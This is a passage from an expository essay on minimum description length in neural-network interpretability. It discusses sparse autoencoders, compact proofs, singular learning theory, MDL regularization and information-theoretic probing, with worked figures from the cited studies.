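Fixing the language in advance rules out this trick, but it does not ensure that the language suits the network. The last section described two ways of adding digits, one in binary and one by moving round a circle of ten points. A language with a built-in binary adder shortens the description of the binary method, and a language with built-in rotations shortens the description of the circular one. Both languages are reasonable, and someone could have chosen either without having seen the network, so the difference in length would reflect the choice of language and would not be evidence about which method the network uses.

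A trained network can still be large enough that some conclusions hold in any reasonable description language. For example, no ordinary language includes a complete table for adding twenty-digit numbers among its instructions. But when two candidate descriptions differ by only a few hundred bits, it is worth trying several codes before drawing a conclusion from the difference.

### Activations and active parts

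One could instead describe the activations that a network produces on a dataset. After attention, the network that finds the largest number has 32 activations at the last position of each sequence, so a full record for all 16.8 million sequences takes about 17 billion bits. This record can be compressed to the 266,240 bits of the weights and a short program, but in an uninteresting way, since the program just runs the network on every sequence. Lossless compression of the activations therefore leads back to the weights, and from there perhaps to the training program.

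Researchers therefore settle for an approximate description in a restricted form. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, as lossy codes of this kind. A short code can show which properties of the input the activations record, but not that later parts of the network use them. Some of the patterns it captures may also come from the data rather than the network. If every sentence about dogs in a dataset were in French, one dictionary entry could stand for both dogs and French.

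Sharkey and Erik disagreed about what such a code shortens. Sharkey had written that training an autoencoder to activate fewer features on each input gives a shorter mathematical description. Erik replied that the dictionary has more features than the network has neurons and reproduces the network imperfectly. He added that someone willing to accept worse performance could also get a shorter description by training a smaller network.

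Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with a dataset. Because of superposition, a network can perform different computations on different inputs, and a description of the network alone misses this. A smaller network that performed equally well would compute more in superposition, so a description of what it does on the data would be about as long as the larger network's. He agreed that an autoencoder is a longer description of the network alone than a list of neurons is. The reduction in length comes from listing which parts are active on each input and then exploiting regularities in that list.

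Erik's best objection is that, with enough features, an autoencoder could have a separate one for every input, so that only one is ever active. The description of each input would be very short, but the whole would explain nothing. Sharkey agreed that this would be a bad description, because its length grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas a description in terms of reusable circuits can cover a new input as a new combination of parts already described.

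For the table of a hundred digits, which network looks simpler depends on what is counted. For any pair of inputs, the network that stores a list uses one stored digit, while the network that adds uses an entry from each of two lists and its adding circuit. The list therefore looks simpler if only active parts are counted. Counting the bits needed to name the stored digits gives a tie, because choosing one of a hundred takes 6.64 bits and so does choosing one of ten twice. The additive description is shorter only when the count includes the parts themselves, which take 332 bits for the list and 86 for the rule. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a corresponding problem in practice, where optimising only for accuracy and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries.

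Even after agreeing on this much, Erik thought the argument rested mostly on the terms "parts", "active" and "compress", which had not been clearly defined. If any program counts as a description, autoencoders are unlikely to be among the short ones, and if only certain parts are allowed, the choice of parts needs a justification. Sharkey said he also wanted a more formal account, perhaps in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, but did not feel well placed to give one.

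Whether a position counts as active depends on a threshold, because no attention share is ever exactly zero in the network that finds the largest number. For example, a number ten below the largest still gets about four millionths as much attention as the largest does. Different thresholds give different description lengths.

A causal definition is better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits a network's weights into components and treats a component as unnecessary on an input if ablating it, fully or partly and in any combination with other unnecessary components, does not change the output much. Someone still has to choose how much change to tolerate, but an experiment can show that a component was wrongly classified as unnecessary. The method looks for components that are individually simple and add up to the original weights, which ties the description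 to the objects that do the computing.

However, this counts the length of the parameters used on an input, which is only a proxy for the length of the computation. Either can be long while the other is short. An attention head applies the same weights to every position, so it does far more computation on a sequence of four thousand numbers than on a sequence of four. Reading an answer from a large table takes very little computation, however many parameters the table fills. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled, and head one part of their discussion "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

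### Proofs about behaviour

In the same exchange, another commenter asked why a formal proof of what a network does on a dataset should not count as the explanation. Gross and colleagues developed this idea with proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a particular network. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy.

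They measure the length of a proof by the steps of the calculation, in practice by the estimated number of arithmetic operations. This choice matters because the brute-force proof, "run the network on every sequence and count the correct answers", fits on one line but takes by far the most operations. If only instructions counted, it would be very hard to find a shorter proof.

They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 copies. Selected results show the trade-off. Accuracies are averaged over the copies, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two.

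| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without splitting off averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | 2^21 | 63.3% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder limit on errors | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |

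The cubic proof is so named because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies on the head passing on a mixture, since several wrong numbers mixed together can do no more harm than the most harmful one alone. The proof can therefore establish that the network is right about 10, 20, 41, 5 by checking simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 41, 5 and 20, 20, 41, 5, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker.

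Shorter proofs need more knowledge of the weights. For instance, with 64 possible numbers, the attention scores form a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pairing of the last number in the sequence with a number that receives attention. Gross and colleagues found that a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of the table. In this pattern, the score depends on the number receiving attention and hardly at all on the last number. A proof can use the pattern instead of the table, but it must then allow for whatever the pattern leaves out.

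The allowance is a severe form of ablation, because a proof has to assume the most damaging values for the unexplained part rather than set it to zero or an average value. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how well one understands the part. If two quantities depend on the same number, a crude bound takes the worst case of each separately, even if no single value of that number could produce both. When one of the quantities is nearly constant in some respect, splitting off its average and bounding only the small remainder avoids most of the loss. In the table above, this step raises the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

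This is fairly good evidence that a proof can be both short and informative only if it draws on real structure in the network. Further support comes from the count of unexplained dimensions, which is the number of values one would still have to look up to know the network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions. Brute force leaves 2^30 (64 output scores on each of 2^24 sequences), and shorter proofs tend to leave fewer. When copies of the network were compared under proofs of the same length, those whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely had better guarantees, but the fit accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation even for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

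A proof, unlike a description of the function, can distinguish between networks with identical outputs. For the additive table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, one could verify a network that adds by checking 2,000 list entries and the 100 pairs of digits the adding circuit might receive. Verifying a network that stores every answer requires checking a million digits. The short proof fails for this second network because the network lacks the weights the proof refers to.

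But proof length also depends on the theorem. Proving that the network always outputs a number between 0 and 63 requires no knowledge of the mechanism, because this follows from the network's design. The shortest proof isn't necessarily the best either, since an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least zero. Length is a useful measure only among proofs of the same claim with similarly strong guarantees.

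The most serious difficulty is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product introduces one small error, but simplifying each matrix separately introduces several, and their worst-case total is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without any information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100.

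Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, a short description could name the right mechanism even though every proof that the mechanism works is long. Failure to find a compact proof is therefore weak evidence against a description. They also worked in a very favourable setting, with one layer, a toy task, and a mechanism they had worked out before writing the proofs. Even so, they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

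*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), responds to these difficulties by proposing "heuristic explanations" and a method called surprise accounting to measure how good they are. ARC funded the work on compact proofs, and it also shared a draft by Gabriel Wu that gives a heuristic explanation of the same network. Gross and colleagues had themselves suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones, which would deal with the hundred errors but give up the strict guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any source, and cites further work by Wu and others in 2024 and by Jaburi and others in 2025. Assessing explanations is probably the best use of compact proofs, because a mechanism that is merely plausible would not yield a short proof with a strong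 guarantee.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

None of these lengths includes the work of making sense of the parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add that cost explicitly. They separate the way a network divides into connected components from what the components compute, and define the compositional description length of an explanation as

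L = L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation).

The first two terms make up the representation complexity, which depends only on how one divides the network. The last term is the length of the description needed to translate what the components do into terms a person understands, and it varies from person to person.

The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or connection takes 16. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared stage feeding separate animal and colour components takes 1,824. Removing the connection from the shared stage to the colour component reduces the total to 1,744. That removal is legitimate only if the connection had no effect, because the procedure must leave the classifier's function unchanged, at least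 within an agreed tolerance.

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each component or connection matters less than the direction of the change. This is true of the last step, which saves bits whatever the number because it removes both weights and wiring, but not of the first. If each component or connection took 64 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would take 2,240 bits and the version with the shared stage 2,304. Above about 75 bits, the single matrix would be the shortest of the three. Whether dividing a network shortens its description at all can thus depend on a number that nobody has a principled way to set.

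Under the parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues, a new division gives a better explanation if it saves at least as many bits in representation complexity as it adds in interpretation. Going from 1,824 to 1,744 bits is worthwhile if interpreting the new components takes at most 80 more bits. The criterion follows from the definition, so it is correct but uninformative until the bits needed for interpretation are measured. Gauderis and colleagues concede that researchers have explored this term much less than the others. They also prove that the total is an upper bound on the shortest possible length of the explanation, so lowering it is a reasonable strategy but doesn't guarantee that the explanation itself gets shorter.

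If the new division only has to preserve the network's outputs, it can also describe a different network, which is a problem for someone who wants to know the mechanism. Someone could start with the network that stores a hundred digits, replace the list with two shorter lists and an adding circuit, and save about 246 bits without changing any output. The result would be shorter and easier to understand, but it would misdescribe how the original network works. Gauderis and colleagues note that when only the overall function has to match, individual components of the original need not correspond to anything in the new version. They also define a stricter standard, under which an explanation must allow someone to reconstruct each component it explains, and suggest including interventions in the comparison. The stricter standard helps only if those components belong to the original network and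 not to its replacement.

### From short to understandable

Gauderis and colleagues offer a guarantee that compression improves explanations, but it depends on the choice of prior. They propose basing the code for representation complexity on a prior that favours representations people are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If a shorter representation is then never harder to interpret, every compression satisfies the parsimony criterion.

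The result is valid, but the condition contains nearly all of the conclusion. If a code gives short names to understandable things, short descriptions in that code will be understandable. Whether an actual code has this property depends on what people find understandable. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the animal-and-colour example lacks it.

They connect the prior to the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of certain intelligent systems. The formal results do not assume the conjecture. If a network's components have no simpler interpretation, they argue, a search under a suitable code will fail to find a shorter description. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a researcher who has found a shorter description under an ordinary code and wonders whether people will understand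 it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gauderis and colleagues point to sparse methods that have produced interpretable components, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that their own components are highly interpretable. But Lillicrap and Kording observed in 2019 that researchers could compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 free parameters, and that nobody found the compressed networks any easier to understand. The successes involve compression into particular forms, chosen partly because people find them readable, so they support sparsity more than brevity. A direct test of brevity would be to give people descriptions of different lengths in the same code and ask them to predict what the network does on new inputs.

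Another reason ordinary description length is a poor model of human understanding is that it ignores the time needed to use a description. A short program can generate a long string of pseudorandom digits, but a person who sees only the digits will find no pattern in them. Similarly, the training program determines every weight, but only after far more computation than a reader could do in their head. Gauderis and colleagues suggest an alternative called epiplexity, which Finzi and others introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Such a measure could explain why the training program is an unsatisfying account of a network, but someone must decide how much computation to allow the observer, and the result would be different for a person with a pencil than for a laboratory with a data centre.

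## Whether training produces short mechanisms

No choice of code will reveal a short mechanism in a network that doesn't contain one. The usual training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it does not directly reward computing them with a short mechanism. If trained networks tend to have short mechanisms anyway, something else about networks or training must explain why.

### Random networks and simple functions

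Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for an explanation in untrained networks. They studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits specifies each function, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units, which can express all of them. They drew its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time.

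Some functions came up repeatedly in the 100 million draws, and they were simple. If all the functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The measure of simplicity was based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which scores a string by how many new patterns appear as it is read. It is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and other measures gave similar results. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity.

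This bias is about strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, while the probability of each falls as about 2^−K, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the probability fell as 2^−0.8K instead, functions 100 bits more complex would be 2^100 times as numerous and each only 2^80 times less likely, so as a group they would be about a million times more likely.

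Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using the tanh activation function and drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They estimated that, with the widest range, the simplest functions were still 10^25 times likelier than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. They then trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other half. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

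The bias also seems to survive training. Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random draws with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the target. This approximately predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. Their evidence from larger problems is less direct. On the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with more widely spread initial weights also generalised worse, but the networks were too large for the full calculation, so the researchers had to estimate complexity in another way. They aimed to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases in the training process.

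### From simple functions to short mechanisms

A bias towards simple functions does not determine how a network computes them. The probability of the function in the table of a hundred digits is the combined probability of all parameter settings that produce it, whether they store the answers or calculate them by addition.

The argument about functions extends to mechanisms only if shorter mechanisms occupy more of the parameter space. Storing a hundred digits requires getting a hundred groups of weights right, while adding requires only twenty groups and an adding circuit. If the other weights can take any value without doing harm, more parameter settings will produce a network that adds than one that stores the digits. But depending on the architecture, the adding circuit might need very precise weights while the stored digits might tolerate a lot of variation, so counting weights isn't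 enough to tell which solution occupies more of the space.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs. Its main results concern an idealised Bayesian learner, which weights each parameter setting according to how well it explains the data. A solution surrounded by many settings that are almost as good gets more total weight.

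The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of good settings around a solution shrinks as one becomes less tolerant of error. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the solution. For small ε, and apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant.

If a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If y has no effect and the loss is x², these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. Specifying one of these settings takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, which for ε = 1/256 is eight bits for the disc and four for the strip. In a model with d parameters whose loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, λ is d/2. In neural networks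 it is usually lower.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a two-part code. The sender and receiver share a network architecture, and a probability distribution gets a short codeword if a large volume of parameter settings produces something close to it. If the network can represent the true distribution exactly, the message for n data points exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n. Each parameter that matters in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to λ, which is about ten bits for a million data points, and a parameter that has no effect adds nothing.

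This code has an advantage over those in the last section because the architecture determines which descriptions are short. But its codewords specify distributions, not mechanisms. The local coefficient is more useful here because it depends on the region around one parameter setting, so it can differ between a network that stores the answers and one that does the addition.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of the local coefficient with how far they could compress language models. They rounded every weight in training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number had an almost perfectly linear relationship with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). Models with larger coefficients also tended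 to be harder to compress by other methods.

The result supports using the coefficient as a measure of compressibility, with some reservations. The argument linking it to rounding is informal, because it compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the region of good settings without checking that the cell fits inside that region. An increase of 0.5 in the loss is also large, since in the usual natural-logarithm units it means that the typical probability given to the right token falls by about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, and estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings. Both quantities rose during training, which might explain some of the correlation.

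These models became harder to compress as they learned, so a preference for solutions with a large volume doesn't mean that training steadily shortens a network's description. There is a lot to learn about language, and a model that has learned more of it takes more bits to describe.

Daniel Murfet, who led the project, had argued in *Simple versus Short* (2024) that a bias towards volume is not simply a bias towards brevity. He considered a machine that reads a program symbol by symbol, with a small probability of misreading each one. These probabilities are the model's parameters. A symbol that has no effect on the output adds nothing to λ. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the symbol adds 1/2. If the program can recover from a misreading, small probabilities of error do less harm, and the symbol adds less than 1/2. The Bayesian learner will therefore assign a higher probability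 to a program that can recover from misreadings than to an equally long program that has the same outputs but cannot recover.

The same reasoning suggests that a longer program could sometimes be favored over a shorter one. If each robust symbol added 1/4 and these amounts simply summed, 150 robust symbols would total 37.5, while 100 fragile ones, at 1/2 each, would total 50. One way to make a program robust is to run it several times and take a majority vote. Anyone searching for the shortest description of such a system would be tempted to leave out the repeated runs and the vote, since the outputs would hardly change. The description would then omit part of the mechanism.

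We don't know whether this happens in networks trained in the usual way. Murfet suggests that "backup heads", attention heads that can take over from others, might be an example. He also stresses that we don't understand how Bayesian learning relates to actual training. Gradient descent follows a path from a starting point and may never reach the region with the largest volume.

### Exact solutions that training misses

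The linguist Roni Katzir and his collaborators have tested whether training finds short, exact solutions when they know one exists. Lan and colleagues used strings of n a's followed by n b's. They built by hand an LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. It predicts these strings perfectly by counting up in memory for each a and down for each b, and it passed every test up to n = 1,500. The best LSTM they trained in the usual way, with training strings up to n = 21 and validation strings up to n = 71, first failed at n = 73.

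Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective rather than to too little training time or poor training settings. A finite sample contains some strings slightly too often by chance, and a network can lower its loss by fitting these accidents. Standard penalties on the size of the weights (L1, which adds up their absolute values, and L2, which adds up their squares) do not prevent this, because a small weight can still have a very precise value. Under all of these objectives, some nearby weight settings had a lower loss than the hand-built network. When the penalty was the number of bits needed to encode the weights, the hand-built network became an optimum, at least in the two-dimensional slices of parameter space that they examined.

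*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six artificial languages. The experiments began with recurrent networks that solve each task exactly and whose units can be connected in any pattern. A genetic algorithm then altered the networks at random and kept those that scored best under a given objective. Each entry in the table below gives the length of the final network in bits, followed by how far its loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

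| Language | Exact network | MDL penalty | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
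| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. With the other objectives, the network grew much larger than the exact solution in every case, and it usually predicted new strings worse as a result.

The MDL penalty did not always keep an exact solution either. For matched parentheses and brackets, it selected an approximate network that was 252 bits shorter than the exact one but needed about nine more bits to encode the training data, which made the two-part code shorter overall. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the exact network would give the shorter total with about thirty times as much data. In toy English, the chosen network assigned zero probability to at least one valid next symbol.

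The large differences in the table also depend on letting the search add new parts. When Abudy and colleagues let it change only the weights and biases, the loss on the first three languages was at most 1.3 per cent above the optimum under every objective. They then ran gradient descent on the same three languages, starting from the exact weights, with L1, L2 or no penalty. The networks drifted away from the exact solution and performed worse on test strings. They could not try the MDL penalty because a weight's code length changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

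These results are consistent with those of Mingard and colleagues, because a strong bias can rule out nearly all of the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit some training data without leading to the exact rule. The standards also differed, since Mingard and colleagues counted only whether a network chose the right label, whereas Abudy and colleagues required it to give every possible next symbol the right probability.

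The trained LSTM shows how preferring the shortest description can mislead someone interpreting a network. "It counts the a's and b's" accurately describes what the LSTM does on every string up to n = 72. A researcher who chose that description because it was the shortest would wrongly predict success at n = 73. The risk is smaller with a network selected by MDL, because the search has already removed most of what a short description would leave out. But the largest network that the MDL penalty selected in the table takes only 431 bits, and nobody has shown that genetic search can do the same for a network with billions of weights.

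### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a long online post, makes a more ambitious case for short mechanisms by proposing that deep learning is a practical version of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal, uncomputable learning method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The author uses "program" to mean a computation built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. The author presents this proposal as a hypothesis and says that many researchers at the leading laboratories already hold some version of it.

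The direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have examined. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a unit that detects dog heads receives strong connections from units that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the network uses the same edge detectors for many objects. A small transformer trained on modular addition learned to add using angles on a circle. The post also cites a 2017 experiment in which one network generalised well when trained on real image labels but memorised random ones. A preference for short programs would explain the difference, since a fairly short rule can produce the real labels but not the random ones.

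Such clear mechanisms are rare, as the author admits, and most of what researchers find inside large networks is messy. The post responds that neuroscientists who studied a games console's processor by measuring and damaging its transistors would also find a mess, even though the processor runs programs. This comparison shows that messy measurements are compatible with a tidy program, but it gives no reason to think that large networks contain one, and it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

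It is also hard to say what it means for a network to contain a program. If someone gradually changed the weights of the network that stores digits until it became the network that adds, its behaviour would change smoothly, with no obvious point at which it stopped storing and started adding. The author accepts that there is not yet a formal account of programs in a continuous space of weights, and hopes that singular learning theory will help provide one.

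One commenter thought that the hypothesis was really about simple functions, because all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights at the same precision and are therefore equally long as programs. The author replied that there is an intermediate level, the "effective program", which can be much smaller than the full set of weights, for instance because some units never activate. Training is sensitive to the effective program, since gradient descent depends only on the current weights and their surroundings, and two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. The distinction is right, but the argument then needs evidence about effective programs, and most of the evidence on simplicity bias concerns functions.

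Commenters also pointed out short programs that training has trouble finding. Suppose the right answer is 1 when an odd number of ten particular bits, out of a hundred, are 1. Stating which ten takes only about 44 bits, but learning them from examples takes on the order of 100^10, or 10^20, steps, because a partly correct guess gives almost no sign that it is close. The author agreed and added pseudorandom functions, which can have short programs but can't be learned by any efficient method, since such a method would break the cryptography based on them. An ideal Bayesian learner would not have trouble with either example. Brevity alone therefore doesn't determine what training finds, because the solution also has to be reachable in small steps that each reduce the loss.

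Another commenter, who had trained in a program-synthesis laboratory, expected networks to be about as modular as living things or programs produced by artificial evolution, with many separate parts but also a good deal of odd coupling between them. Training should then find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest". This view fits the evidence better than the stronger hypothesis does. If it is right, short descriptions are worth looking for, but there is little reason to believe the shorter of two fairly short ones over the other.

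### Training networks to have short circuits

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce short mechanisms, one option is to change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing the great majority of their weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level.

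In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit in the resulting circuit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly sixteen times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

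For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability.

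The comparison with ordinary models suggests that standard training does not produce circuits that are short when measured in individual units and connections. The same networks may still have short mechanisms in some other set of parts, such as directions that combine many units. Gao and colleagues also reported early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer. Matching activations at every layer is a stronger requirement than matching outputs, but the sparse model could still compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's in a different way. Its short circuits would therefore be hypotheses about the ordinary model that need to be tested on that model.

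## Finding short descriptions of activations

Activations are easy to record, so many interpretability methods start from them. A probe measures how briefly a known property of the inputs can be described given the activations. A sparse autoencoder is used to find a short code for the activations themselves.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using only the activations for each word, those activations contain information about parts of speech. Researchers originally judged probes by their accuracy.

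However, a probe can be accurate because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that if "dog" was tagged as a preposition, it was tagged that way everywhere it appeared. On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model, a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with a large gap between the two scores, because their accuracy on real tags depends less on memorisation.

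Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, scored probes by the number of bits needed to send the tags to a receiver who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. One of their methods is the online code described earlier, but the sender and receiver retrain the probe after each block of tags instead of after every tag. Their data had 950,028 words and 45 possible tags.

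1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the tags without a model, at log₂ 45, or about 5.49, bits each.
2. The sender and receiver train identical probes on those tags. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, which ends at 0.2 per cent of the data.
3. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this for blocks ending at 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 per cent.

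If the first block has t₁ tags and there are K possible tags, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

A probe that has to memorise each word separately learns more slowly than one that finds a pattern, so its total code length is greater even if it ends up just as accurate. The results for ELMo were as follows, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

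| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones at this layer, but the code for the random tags was 75 per cent longer. (Voita and Titov write that the random tags took at least twice as many bits, which is true only of the other two layers.) Of the ten versions of the probe they tried on layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

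Voita and Titov also used a two-part code that sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision where precision matters less. It gave similar lengths and removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which still uses MDL probing, cites earlier evidence that online codes usually give much tighter estimates than codes of this type.

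Code length is clearly a better measure than accuracy here, although the control task is less reliable than it seems. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) rightly questions this, because the tags depend only on the word's identity, which activations usually encode. A short code shows only that a probe of a certain kind can quickly learn to read a property from the activations.

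### Information that a network does not use

A network can hold information that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy (chance is 50), about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Most of this information probably came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent in networks that learned their word vectors from scratch.

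In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent, compared with 56 per cent after removing the same number of random directions. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property would affect word prediction. Elazar and colleagues tested the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries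 in earlier layers.

Code length also does not show how a network uses information. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied networks that tend to predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share all their words. "The cat chased the dog" shares all its words with "the dog chased the cat" but does not follow from it. On test sentences designed to expose this shortcut, an ordinary network scored 38.9 per cent and a network trained to avoid it scored 74.0. The debiased network relied less on word overlap, yet an online code compressed the overlap labels by a factor of 4.9 for that network and only 3.2 for the ordinary one. Perhaps a network must detect overlap to avoid the errors it causes, in which case it does use the information, but in a way that the code length does not reveal.

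Ease of extraction may still help predict what a network will learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports an earlier finding by Lovering and others that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how extractable it was before fine-tuning and how much evidence the new training data gave for it. This finding helps predict the effects of further training, but it doesn't show what an already trained network is doing.

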